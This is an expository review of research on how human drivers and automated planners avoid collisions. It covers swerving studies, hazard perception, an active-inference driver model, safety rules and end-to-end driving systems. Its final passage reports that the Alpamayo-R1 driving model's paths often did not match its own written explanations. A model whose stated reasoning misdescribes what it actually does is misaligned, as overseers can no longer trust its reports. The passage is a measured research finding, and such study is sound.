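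### The dispute over swerving into danger

Many drivers swerve in the direction the other car is already moving, and researchers disagree about what this shows about their judgement. When a car crosses from the right, the driver with right of way often swerves left, and the two cars meet on the far side of the road. Weber and Färber (2015), in *Driver Reactions in Critical Crossing Situations*, call this "swerving into danger" and report that it becomes more likely when drivers have less time to react.

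Some researchers think drivers make this choice irrationally, or at best by a crude rule of thumb. Weber recounts Kramer and Israel's analysis of more than 2,100 crash reports, which describes a kind of grasping reflex. In every junction crash where they saw this reflex, the driver had swerved in the direction the other car was going, and they judged that the crash would not have happened without the swerve. Weber also mentions a simulator experiment in which only 9.5% of participants could correctly say afterwards which way they had swerved. This suggests that the participants chose with little conscious thought, though a person can choose sensibly and still forget the details.

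*How do drivers avoid collisions* offers some experimental support. In a simulator, 45 drivers faced a car crossing at a right angle, an oncoming car and a pedestrian. Braking alone was the most common response in all three scenes, and nobody swerved for the crossing car, which left the most time to react. With the oncoming car and the pedestrian, many drivers swerved towards the hazard. These drivers began to swerve sooner than those who swerved away, but they braked later and less effectively and were more likely to collide.

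Johnson and colleagues reply that such judgments suffer from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was at the time. A researcher who calls a swerve wrong knows that the other car kept going, but the driver had to choose without knowing this. The other car might have stopped or turned back, and then the same swerve could have been right.

In the junction experiments, the right direction to swerve depended partly on whether the crossing car kept moving. In some of Weber's scenes it did, so swerving left was bound to end in a collision, while hard braking and a swerve to the right would have avoided it. Weber also describes a Polish study by Stańczyk and colleagues in which the car from the right stopped in the driver's lane and left no room on the right, so the only way round was to the left. A driver who has just seen a car pull out cannot know whether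 it will stop.

Crash files also leave out drivers who swerved in the same way without crashing, which makes the files weaker evidence of bad judgement. Weber cites this problem as a reason for running experiments.

The Leeds results also count against a fixed reflex. In the shallow version, drivers steered towards the shoulder, the way the oncoming car was moving, and nearly all escaped. In the steep version, most steered the opposite way and also escaped. Drivers who always steered the way the other car was moving would have done badly in one of the two versions. *Analysis of human's emergency avoiding maneuver while driving a car* reaches a similar conclusion from a French simulator experiment, in which drivers with only about 1.5 s left tended to use the available visual cues to choose a "rational" way out.

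This is a good defence of the direction drivers choose, but not of how they brake. Hard braking would have helped in most of these scenes whichever way the other car went, so an assessor doesn't need to know how the scene ended to criticise a driver for braking late or weakly. Johnson and Engström work for Waymo, which has a commercial interest in how people judge evasive manoeuvres.

### The limits of simulators

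Participants in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt, so they may swerve into an oncoming lane or off the road more readily than they would in real traffic, or may give up sooner when a collision looks certain. A simulator can't show which of these happens, because finding out would require exposing people to real danger.

Simulators also don't fully reproduce the forces of a hard swerve, and drivers judge a swerve partly by the push they feel from the seat. Weber's method avoids this problem by using a real car, but the other vehicle is still only an image.

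Surprise is also hard to maintain. Weber's participants rated their second emergency as less surprising than the first, and Weber excluded eight people who had braked too early in both. The Leeds experiment surprised each person only once. This was a better test of an unprepared driver, but it gave only one response per person, so it can't show whether the three people who escaped in the medium version were more skilful than the others or just luckier.

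The greatest difference from a real road may be that the other car follows a script. In the Leeds experiment, it kept to its path whatever the participant did. A real oncoming driver might wake up and swerve back, perhaps into the gap the first driver has chosen.

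## How drivers predict what other road users will do

When an oncoming car crosses the centre line, a driver who can guess why can better predict where it will go next. If the other driver is overtaking a cyclist, they will probably return to their own lane within a few seconds, but if they have fallen asleep, they may continue off the road.

A driver has a causal model of a scene if they understand why other road users are moving as they are and what would change if they themselves braked or steered. This goes further than knowing which events tend to follow which. For example, brake lights usually come on just before a car slows, but they don't slow it. Pressing the brake pedal turns on the lights and slows the car. A driver who understands this can work out that a car with broken brake lights will still slow down for a queue.

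The driver's model should also include how other road users will respond to the driver's own actions. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. If the driver slows down, the pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross, and the van behind may have to brake. If the driver keeps the same speed, the pedestrian will probably stay where she is. A driver who only projected everyone's current motion forward would expect her to stand still in both cases.

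### Hazards that nobody can see yet

Causal knowledge is especially useful when the danger is out of sight. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, sensible drivers brake even though the ball is harmless, because something set it rolling and a child may be coming after it. A bus at a stop calls for similar reasoning, because a passenger getting off may walk round the front of the bus into the road.

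Psychologists call this skill hazard perception. *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* divides it into detecting a hazard, understanding why it is hazardous and anticipating how it will move. The paper describes hazard perception as the only driving skill that researchers have consistently linked to crashes.

In a typical hazard perception test, people watch film shot from a driver's seat and click on any road user who is about to cause a conflict. Their score is their average response time. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* used a test like this. Half of it came from an older version whose scores predicted how often people braked heavily in everyday driving. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, tested prediction more directly by blacking out each clip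 and asking what would happen next.

Experienced drivers can be much faster than novices at identifying hazards. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, novices lying in a brain scanner took an average of 3.58 s to respond to filmed hazards, while experienced drivers took 1.32 s. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 30 m in the extra 2.26 s. However, these are times to report a hazard on a screen, and a novice who is slow to call something dangerous may still brake promptly when it moves.

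Novices seem to respond late because they take longer to judge a hazard dangerous, not because of poor eyesight or inattention. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many studies found that novices looked at a hazard about as soon as experienced drivers did but took longer to respond. *Self-explaining roads* adds that all drivers look at conspicuous objects, while only experienced ones look at inconspicuous details that matter for driving.

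*The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, 2003) tested whether drivers look for hidden hazards. The researchers tracked the eyes of 72 people in a simulator: 24 novices aged 16 or 17 with at most six months' experience, 24 experienced drivers aged 19 to 29, and 24 aged 60 to 75. In one scene, a truck stood just before a pedestrian crossing and hid part of it. No pedestrian appeared, because the researchers didn't want to make the drivers more wary. They recorded only whether the driver looked at the truck's front edge, where a pedestrian would have emerged.

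| What the driver needed to check | Novices | Experienced, 19 to 29 | Experienced, 60 to 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible pedestrian whom a turning car ahead might have to brake for | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |
| The crossing hidden by a parked truck | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Oncoming traffic hidden by a truck waiting to turn left | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Oncoming traffic hidden by a truck, when turning left oneself | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

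Every group did worse when the hazard was hidden, and nine in ten novices drove past the truck without checking for a pedestrian. The gap between the two younger groups was too small to be statistically reliable in any single scene, but novices did worst on all seven measures. The oldest drivers' advantage is harder to interpret. Pradhan and colleagues suspect that these drivers look more carefully to make up for weaker eyesight and slower reactions. The oldest drivers also die in crashes at almost the same rate as drivers in their early twenties.

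Novices can learn some of this quickly. In *The Effects of PC-Based Training on Novice Drivers' Risk Awareness* (Pradhan, Fisher and Pollatsek, 2005), twelve learners spent about 90 minutes at a computer, marking places on overhead plans of a road where something might be hidden. When they drove a simulator three to five days later, they looked at the risky places 48.6% of the time, compared with 30.7% for twelve untrained learners. The benefit was just as large in six scenes that the training had not included. The trained learners had apparently learned something more general than a list of places to look, although the new scenes came from the same broad categories as the old ones.

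### A computer model of the driver's predictions

Schumann's team built the computer model that reproduced the main outcomes of the Leeds head-on experiment to help explain how a driver predicts and then acts. They based it on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that says people choose the actions they expect to keep surprise low and bring about preferred outcomes. The theory treats preferences as a kind of expectation. A driver "expects" not to crash, so a crash counts as very surprising even if it is likely.

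The simulated driver repeats a cycle every 0.2 s. It begins by working out how the other vehicle is moving. For a vehicle straight ahead, it has no direct access to distance or speed, only to the size of the image and its looming. An error *δφ* in judging the visual angle of a car of width *W* at distance *d* produces an error in distance of roughly

*δd* ≈ (*d*²/*W*)·*δφ*

so tripling the distance makes the error nine times as large. The simulated driver also can't detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second. At 22.5 m behind a car 1.72 m wide, that hides any closing speed below about 0.6 m/s. At 45 m it hides anything below about 2.5 m/s.

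Next, the simulated driver predicts what the other vehicle might do over the following six seconds. It keeps 75 guesses about the vehicle's state and moves each one forward using simple car physics, with random changes to the acceleration and steering. For every oncoming car, some of these guesses would cross the centre line, so Schumann and colleagues bias the sampling towards futures in which people follow the rules of the road. The supplement to *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, by Schumann, Engström and colleagues, describes an early version in which a future with the oncoming car in the wrong lane has one fiftieth the weight of a future with it in its own lane.

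The bias weakens once the other driver breaks a rule, because the model gives less weight only to futures in which that driver follows the rules less closely than now. While an oncoming car is in its own lane, crossing the line would be less compliant, so few predicted futures include it. Once the car has crossed, staying across is no worse than the present, so the simulated driver gives that possibility as much weight as a return to the lane. As a result, the range of places where the car might end up suddenly widens.

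Surprise then builds up as evidence that the current plan is bad. At each step, the model subtracts the current plan's expected score from the best score any future could have, multiplies the difference by a small constant, and adds the result to a running total. When the total reaches 1, the simulated driver makes a new plan. Until then, it keeps the old plan and extends it by another 0.2 s.

Suppose the current plan is certain to end in a crash in two seconds, at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The model deducts 10,000 points for each of the 20 remaining time steps. Multiplied by the constant, about 0.0000011, this adds about 0.22 to the total per step, so the total passes 1 after a second. If only half of the imagined futures contain the crash, the total takes 1.8 s to pass 1. This example holds the danger steady, but in a real conflict it usually grows. Because the total depends on how bad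 the plan has become, an odd event that doesn't affect the driver adds nothing to it. The simpler accumulator described earlier needs a separate rule for which surprises matter.

To make a new plan, the computer draws 100 candidate sequences of braking, accelerating and steering. It keeps the best ten, draws another 100 similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. It scores each plan by its expected free energy,

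*G* = −Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value)

where the sum runs over the next six seconds and the lowest *G* wins. Pragmatic value is high when the driver keeps to the desired speed and lane, uses the controls gently, leaves a safety margin and avoids a collision, or at least hits more slowly. Epistemic value is the information a plan is likely to yield. Driving in the opposing lane costs 1,000 points per step and leaving the road costs 15,000, which helps explain why the simulated driver prefers to swerve into the opposing lane when both sides are open.

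### One braking response from start to finish

In Schumann and colleagues' braking example, two cars travel at 15 m/s (34 mph), 1.5 s apart. The car in front starts to brake at t = 0.8 s. The simulated driver behind doesn't perceive this until t = 1.4 s, because the cars' speeds are still close and the image of the car ahead has hardly begun to grow.

From 1.4 s, most of the imagined futures end in a collision and surprise builds quickly, reaching the threshold at 2.0 s. The simulated driver then compares new plans and chooses hard braking over braking and changing lane, because at this fairly low speed the model penalizes losing speed less than leaving the lane. The car starts to slow at 2.2 s, after the 0.2 s the model allows for moving a foot between the pedals.

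The response time of 1.4 s therefore consists of 0.6 s to perceive the braking, 0.6 s to accumulate evidence and 0.2 s to move a foot. In that time the car travels 21 m, nearly all of the original 22.5 m gap. It avoids a crash only because the car ahead is still moving forward.

In another run, the cars were travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph), 1 s apart. The simulated driver perceived the braking after only 0.2 s and replanned 0.4 s later, this time braking and steering around the other car. Schumann and colleagues attribute the quicker perception to a shorter distance. But a 1 s gap at that speed is 25 m, slightly more than in the slower example, so random variation between runs may explain it better. The new plan left the car straddling two lanes, and the simulated driver had to replan twice more to correct this.

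### Tests in three kinds of conflict

The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behavior in two kinds of conflict, then tried the same settings on a third. For rear-end conflicts, they ran 896 simulations at different speeds and gaps. The simulated driver took longer to brake when the gap was longer, much as people did in the earlier experiments covered by a meta-analysis, and braked harder when the situation was more urgent. It also tended to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones. No study of people has yet measured that choice in enough detail to check the prediction.

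In the head-on conflict, the simulated driver usually avoided a collision in the steep and shallow incursions but collided in 82.3% of the medium ones, close to the human rate of 19 in 22. Its steering times were less similar to the participants', and in the shallow incursions it typically steered at least half a second later than they did.

The third conflict came from a Canadian simulator study by Ziraldo's team. Participants approached a junction on a green light, and a car on the right turned right on red into their lane. In one version, the car had been waiting at the stop line and pulled out when the participant was about 4 s away. In the other, it crossed the line without stopping when the participant was about 1.5 s from the junction. The researchers used only each person's first conflict, which left 26 people per version, and compared them with 96 simulations of each version.

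People and the simulated driver both avoided most collisions with the car that had been waiting but often hit the one that hadn't stopped. Their median response times generally differed by no more than 0.2 s. This is the best evidence for the model, because the same parameters worked in a new conflict without being adjusted to fit these drivers. The researchers did, however, have to add the rule that a car turning on red should yield.

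### What more planning would change

Some drivers in the medium head-on conflict may have crashed because they couldn't consider enough options in time. To test this, Schumann and colleagues let the simulated driver evaluate ten times as many plans. The collision rate fell from 82.3% to 51.6% in the medium version and from 6.3% to 3.1% in the shallow version.

So a limited search often missed a way out. But half of the medium conflicts still ended in a crash after the longer search, which suggests that thinking harder would rescue only some drivers. The others can't tell which way the oncoming car will go, however long they plan. With the randomness removed from its predictions, the simulated driver steered early towards the opposing lane and avoided every collision. That early swerve relied on unjustified certainty about the oncoming car's path, and it could have caused a crash if the oncoming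 driver had turned back.

Faster reactions didn't always help either. A version that replanned at every step, without waiting for evidence to build up, avoided all the collisions at the junction but usually crashed in the shallow head-on conflict. It braked at once, before it could predict which side would be clear, and stopped in the other car's path, where it could no longer move sideways.

These results describe a computer's search procedure, and nobody supposes that drivers compare a thousand plans in half a second. The human data also don't show how limited people's planning is, because the overall match with human behaviour changed little when the team varied the number of candidate plans in a separate analysis.

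### Rival explanations

Drivers might not need to work out other people's motives. On Gibson and Crooks's account, a driver steers to stay within the field of safe travel and slows when it becomes shorter than the distance needed to stop. When a car pulls out, the field shrinks and the driver responds to that. The idea fits the way people describe driving, and Schumann's team treat the low-cost plans in their model as similar to the opportunities for action that Gibson later called affordances. But the edges of the field depend on where other people are about to go, so the account still has to explain how drivers know this.

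A second possibility is that drivers act directly on what they see. They can judge from looming how long they have before hitting something straight ahead. For a vehicle coming from the side, they can use the angle at which it appears. Suppose a driver is 30 m from a junction at 13.4 m/s, and another car is 15 m from it at 6.7 m/s. The other car appears about 27° to the side. A second later, both have covered just under half of their distance, and the angle is still 27°. A constant angle with a growing image means the cars are on course to collide. If the other car slows, the angle widens, and the driver can see that it will pass behind them even if they don't know why it slowed.

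Drivers may rely on rules of thumb, such as braking first and swerving only if a gap opens, or watching the front of any stopped bus. These rules take almost no time to apply and can work well in familiar places. Drivers may instead simulate the physics of the scene in their heads, as somebody might when judging whether a stack of plates will topple.

The model contains parts of several of these ideas, so removing its parts one at a time gives some evidence about them. Without the looming threshold, the simulated driver braked too early when following another car at a long gap. Removing the threshold made little difference in the head-on and junction conflicts, where the important movement was sideways. Looming therefore seems to explain much of the timing of drivers' responses behind a braking car, but much less elsewhere. A cue-based account that also included the angle to the other car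 might do better, and Schumann and colleagues suggest adding that cue to their model.

Predicting other cars' movements from physics alone worked badly in ordinary traffic. Schumann and colleagues simulated two cars approaching each other at 15 m/s, each staying in its own lane. Without a bias towards expecting others to follow the rules, the simulated driver pulled aside, braked or did both, though nothing was wrong. With the bias, it drove on normally in all but one of 20 runs. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that other changes to the model could have a similar effect. At the junction, the simulated driver without the bias avoided nearly every collision, whereas people often crashed. This is consistent with real drivers losing time because they trust others to give way.

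Any account based on visible motion has more difficulty explaining how drivers respond to hidden hazards. A driver who looks at the front edge of a parked truck is responding to a possible pedestrian they can't see. A rule of thumb can explain the look, since a driver can follow "check in front of trucks" without reasoning about pedestrians. The trained learners' results are harder to explain this way, because they did equally well in scenes they hadn't practised, unless they had learned a broad rule.

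These results do not specifically support active inference. Removing epistemic value, the part that rewards gathering information, made almost no difference in the three conflicts. Without it, the model is close to an ordinary robotics planning method that picks the best action on average under uncertainty. Schumann and colleagues accept this, but argue that information matters more when something blocks the view. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version of the model to driving past an object that hides the road, and found that the same scoring principle produced human-like caution. That version reacted too quickly to sudden events to describe how drivers respond in emergencies.

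The comparisons also involve cut-down versions of one model, which is a weak test of rival theories. Supporters of visual cues or rules of thumb could build a complete model from them and tune it just as carefully. The team did test one outside model in the head-on conflict, a machine-learning system trained on traffic recordings, and it matched people poorly. Its training data probably contained few emergencies.

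The head-on and junction experiments mainly varied the other car's path and timing, so they can't show whether drivers respond to motion cues alone. A better experiment would keep the motion identical and change only the reason for it. For example, a car could approach a junction at the same speed in two scenes, once with a green light and once with a red one. If drivers on the other road responded at different times, motion cues alone could not explain the difference.

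### What the model leaves out

The researchers tuned 13 of the model's 26 main parameters by hand. Small changes to most of these have little effect, but the fit depends heavily on how fast surprise accumulates and how many points the simulated driver loses for a collision. The researchers chose those two values because they reproduced human behaviour, so they are not independent measurements of anything in a driver's mind. The simulated driver also has the same preferences in every run, and its response times vary less than people's.

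Another gap is that the researchers coded only the traffic rule that mattered in each scenario, such as keeping to a lane or giving way. A driver at an unfamiliar junction has to work out which rules apply and whether local drivers obey them. Turning right on a red light is normal in much of North America and often illegal in Europe, so drivers should make different predictions about the same approaching car in the two places.

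Each test had one other vehicle and no pedestrians. The looming threshold applies only to things straight ahead, and the model has no equivalent limit for noticing somebody who steps in from the side. It also doesn't represent darkness, fog or glare. These omissions matter because Waymo, which employs four of the model's seven authors, uses a version of the model to judge its robotaxis.

The other vehicle in the model also never reacts to the simulated driver. This leaves out half of a causal model, as defined at the start of this section. The simulated driver can work out how braking would change its own path, but it expects everyone else to do the same thing whether it brakes or not. Sounding the horn at a drifting car, for example, can't wake the other driver. In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues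 later extended the approach to two simulated road users who respond to each other.

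## How an automated planner chooses a manoeuvre

An automated driving system has to notice, predict, choose and act, as a driver does, but it repeats these steps at regular intervals. Several times a second, the planner computes a path for the next few seconds, the car follows the first small part of it, and the planner starts again with newer information. Most planners do this even on an empty road, whereas people tend to keep a plan until something surprises them.

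### One planning cycle

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph towards a woman standing at the kerb. It begins each cycle by sensing its surroundings. If it has cameras, lidar and radar, the cameras record colour and shape, the lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and the radar measures how fast things are approaching. Software combines the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a label such as "pedestrian".

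Tracking then matches each object to the same object in earlier cycles, which gives its speed and direction. Two sightings are rarely enough to measure speed accurately. If each position is accurate to 10 cm and the sightings are 0.1 s apart, the calculated speed could be wrong by 2 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. Averaging over more sightings reduces the error but takes time, and the woman may have left the kerb by then.

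Next, the system predicts several things each road user might do and gives each possibility a probability. The woman might have a 90% chance of staying where she is and a 10% chance of stepping out. The planner generates candidate paths for the car, scores them against these predictions, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, describe a system that can compare 53 candidates in a cycle. It develops 21 of them from typical shapes found in recorded driving and 32 from random noise. Each candidate is a list of eight positions covering the next four seconds. A small network estimates how well each one would do at avoiding a collision that is the car's fault (NC), staying on drivable road (DAC), keeping a safe time to collision (TTC), making progress (EP) and riding comfortably (C). It combines the estimates, which run from 0 to 1, into

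score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12

A path that is certain to hit someone scores zero, however comfortable it is, but a path that might hit someone loses surprisingly little. Suppose that braking earns full marks for safety but only 0.4 for progress and 0.5 for comfort, for a total of 0.67. Suppose also that carrying on earns full marks for everything except no-collision (NC) and time-to-collision (TTC), which fall as the risk of a crash rises. Carrying on then scores higher than braking until that risk reaches about 25%. Wang and colleagues chose the formula because a standard benchmark uses it to score plans. On a real road, a planner would need a much heavier penalty for hitting people.

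NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model, gives 100 ms as the typical time allowed for one decision, but the car can take longer to respond. If the sensors take a reading every 100 ms and the computer needs 110 ms to turn it into a path, a woman who steps out just after a reading won't affect the car's path for 210 ms. The car covers 2.8 m in that time. Tracking may need another cycle or two to confirm that she is moving, and the brakes need time to build up force, so a total of 0.3 to 0.5 s is more realistic.

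*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulator tests of driving networks with added delay. The networks completed at least 92% of routes with delays of up to 100 ms, but with 200 ms they completed at most 8% and collided on at least 83%. People drive safely with much longer delays because they anticipate, so the sharp drop probably occurred because the networks treated old images as current. The threshold would differ for another system or speed.

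### Scoring an ambiguous pedestrian

A common method is to choose the path with the lowest expected loss. For each path, the planner scores how bad each possible outcome would be, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results.

Suppose the woman is now 15 m ahead and the car, still at 30 mph, needs 0.3 s to respond. If she steps out and the car brakes hard, at 7 m/s², it will still hit her at about 11 mph. Swerving can move the car 1.5 m to the side just before it reaches her, but that puts it partly in the oncoming lane, and she may keep walking into its new path. The costs in the table are invented, and the lowest expected cost at each probability is in bold.

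| Manoeuvre | Cost if she stays | Cost if she steps out | Expected cost at 1% chance of stepping out | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | **10** | 100 | 500 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 200 | 11.9 | **29** | 105 |
| Swerve | 50 | 100 | 50.5 | 55 | **75** |

Continuing is best below a probability of about 1.2%, braking from there to about 29%, and swerving above that. The woman's position and the car's speed are the same in every column. The planner chooses a different manoeuvre in each because the prediction system's estimate of her intention differs.

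The size of an error in the estimated probability matters less than whether it changes the car's manoeuvre. If the true chance is 5% and the system estimates 1%, the car carries on at an expected cost of 50, when braking would have had an expected cost of 19.5. If the true chance is 70% and the system estimates 60%, the error is larger but changes nothing, because the car swerves either way.

The planner's choice also depends on the penalty assigned to each outcome. A lorry close behind might raise the penalty for braking unnecessarily from 10 to 100. Braking would then never be the best choice, and the planner would switch straight from continuing to swerving at a probability of about 5%. Engineers have to judge how bad a rear-end crash is compared with a brush with oncoming traffic, because sensors can't measure this.

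### A worst-case rule for following distance

Nobody can check whether the chance that one particular woman would step out was 5%. Worst-case rules avoid this problem by assuming limits on what other people might do and requiring the car to be safe whatever they do within those limits. The limits can't allow for everything physically possible, because there may then be no safe path, as with the oncoming car earlier.

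Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed the best-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They note that no car can guarantee its own safety, because a car surrounded by others in the middle lane can do nothing if one of them drives into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes.

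The rule for following another car sets a minimum gap of

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula imagines that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car accelerates at a until it responds, then brakes at b_min, the least it can be relied on to manage. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

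With both cars at 15 m/s (34 mph), a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap is about 26 m for a response time of 0.5 s and 51 m for 1.5 s. The extra second adds more than the 15 m a car covers at a steady 15 m/s, because the rule assumes the rear car accelerates throughout the response time and so starts braking at 18 m/s instead of 16.

Under these settings, the 22.5 m gap between the two cars in the earlier braking example was too short even for a driver who responds in half a second. But if the rear car could be relied on to brake at 7 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the gap required with a half-second response would shrink from 26 m to 12 m, a reduction about as large as quicker reactions can provide.

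When the gap becomes too short, the rear car may use any acceleration up to the limit during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front if the assumptions hold. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) sees the main value of the approach in breaking the vague goal of safety into conditions that people can check. A computer can apply the rule to each nearby car separately and follow the strictest result, which keeps the calculation short.

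The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards, that the rear car's brakes deliver b_min on the current road surface, and that the sensors measure the gap and both speeds correctly. The guarantee does not apply if the front car hits a stationary lorry, because it then stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. Raising b_max covers more cases but lengthens the gap. If b_max were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, and the half-second gap would grow to about 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because choosing them means deciding what road users may expect of one another.

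For two cars driving towards each other, the rule requires enough room for both to stop. That is about 80 m if each car is travelling at 15 m/s, responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². The rule assumes that the other driver will brake, but a driver who has fallen asleep will not. In that case the rule can be used to determine who was responsible, but not which way the car should steer. A separate rule in the same set requires a car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

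### Keeping a second option open

A planner does not always have to choose at once. In contingency planning, it looks for a first move that suits several futures and prepares a separate continuation for each. *RACP* (2024) writes this as choosing the plan that minimizes

J_shared(0 to t_b) + Σ p(λ)·J_conting(t_b to T, λ)

J_shared is the cost of the common first part, which lasts until the branching time t_b. For each intention λ that the other road user might have, J_conting is the cost of the matching continuation up to the planning horizon T, and p(λ) is the probability of that intention.

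In the earlier scene with the woman and her bicycle, the car was 60 m away, travelling at 30 mph, and could either stop for her or drive past. A planner that responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 16.8 m to stop, so it could hold its speed for another 3.2 s and still be able to stop. A person who takes 1.5 s to respond would have to choose within 2.0 s. But a planner that waited the full 3.2 s would have no margin for a wet road. Slowing down at once, as in the earlier example, would keep both options open for longer.

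*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates the latest moment at which the car can still reach both continuations of its plan, so the planner can delay the choice until then. If the plan branches too early, the other road user's intention may still be unclear, and the car may commit to the wrong continuation. The intention may still be unclear even at the latest moment.

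Some methods do not weight the futures by probability. In *LookOut* (2021), the first move must be safe in all the predicted futures, including unlikely ones. This protects the car only if the dangerous future is among those predicted, so the system has to generate a varied set of predictions. Recorded driving is little help in deciding how much weight to give each future, because a recording shows only the one that happened.

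The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes these proactive plans from reactive ones. Its example of a proactive plan is a car at a junction that drives on if another vehicle stays clear and stops if that vehicle turns across the car's path. It also includes sensor failure among the events a car needs a contingency plan for.

### Road users that the sensors cannot see

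Occlusion, the hiding of one object behind another, makes prediction harder because the planner has nothing to track. The planner can still work out where someone might be. If a van hides three metres of pavement, a pedestrian could be anywhere along that stretch. When the sensors detect that part of it is empty, the planner can rule that part out. If that part goes out of sight again, the planner must allow for someone having walked into it.

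Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine this kind of bookkeeping with a branching plan that takes into account that the car will soon see more. The car can approach a blind corner at moderate speed if it would still have time to stop for somebody there, and drive on if the corner is empty. This reduces unnecessary slowing and guarantees that the car avoids a collision as long as hidden road users move within the assumed limits. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated the planner in a simulated scenario.

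Sight distance limits speed in the same way as a visible obstacle. If a child could appear 10 m ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s², a system that responds in 0.3 s can stop in time from about 22 mph, while a driver who takes 1.5 s can do so only from about 12 mph. If the child could appear 3 m ahead, even the automated system would have to slow to about 10 mph. A car that allowed for every possible appearance would crawl past every row of parked vehicles, so planners have to assume limits on where and how fast people emerge.

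Planners that ignore hidden traffic can make bad decisions in ordinary scenes. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) simulates a car behind a stopped vehicle on a two-lane road. After an oncoming car passes, a planner that considers only visible traffic pulls out to overtake and hits another vehicle. A planner that allows for a hidden vehicle in the oncoming lane avoids the crash.

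A planner can avoid a collision without responding well. *OnCue* reports 29 situations in which a planner avoided a hidden cyclist when it had 1 s to react but collided when it had 3 s. In those 1 s tests, the planner's car was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so it may have passed before the cyclist reached its path. *OnCue* therefore also checks whether the car braked.

### Separate modules or one trained network

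In a modular system, engineers build separate programs for detecting, tracking, predicting and planning, and each passes its results to the next in a form people can read. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, they can check whether the system failed to detect her or detected her but predicted that she would wait. But each handover loses information. The tracker may pass on her position and speed but not that she has just looked over her shoulder.

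An end-to-end network learns every step from sensor data to driving. Training compares its output with recorded driving and uses the error to adjust every part of the network, so the early stages learn to keep the information that helps the later ones. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its modular code with such a network, partly because its engineers found human values hard to write down as rules. However, recorded driving contains few emergencies, and NVIDIA's researchers describe end-to-end systems as fragile in the rare, dangerous situations where they have the fewest training examples.

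The two designs overlap. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said on a podcast cited by Understanding AI that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system and doesn't rule out separate modules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components that the company trains together. One combines the sensor readings for quick reactions, another interprets unusual scenes, and the third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths. The components also produce explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, which other software can check.

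Waymo now argues openly against relying on end-to-end systems alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), an executive says they could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. All four companies are selling their own approach, and their arguments about design cannot replace results that can be compared across companies.

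### Models that reason about unusual scenes

A planner that considers only free space would drive past a burning car beside the road if the lane is clear. Since about 2025, several developers have added a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text and so provides general knowledge about things like fires and police officers. In Waymo's design, such a model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A vision-language-action model also produces the path.

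Alpamayo-R1 is a planner that writes a short explanation linking the scene to a driving decision, then generates a path. In difficult recorded scenes, a version with reasoning predicted paths that differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.87 m over six seconds, compared with 0.99 m for a version trained only on paths. Both figures use the closest of six predicted paths, so they understate the likely error for a car, which can follow only one.

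The researchers also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% without reasoning, and came too close to another road user in 3%, compared with 4%. The margins of error for the close encounters were 2 and 3 points respectively, so the test can't show that reasoning prevented them. Other traffic followed its recorded movements and didn't react to the car. The researchers discarded events in which the car strayed more than 4 m from the recorded path, because the simulated images became unreliable there, and this could have excluded some large evasive swerves.

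The car's path doesn't always match the written explanation. Before a final stage of training, Alpamayo-R1's path matched its stated reasoning only 62% of the time. Rewarding good explanations alone improved the explanations but lowered the match rate to 53%. Also rewarding consistency between the reasoning and the path raised the rate to 85%.

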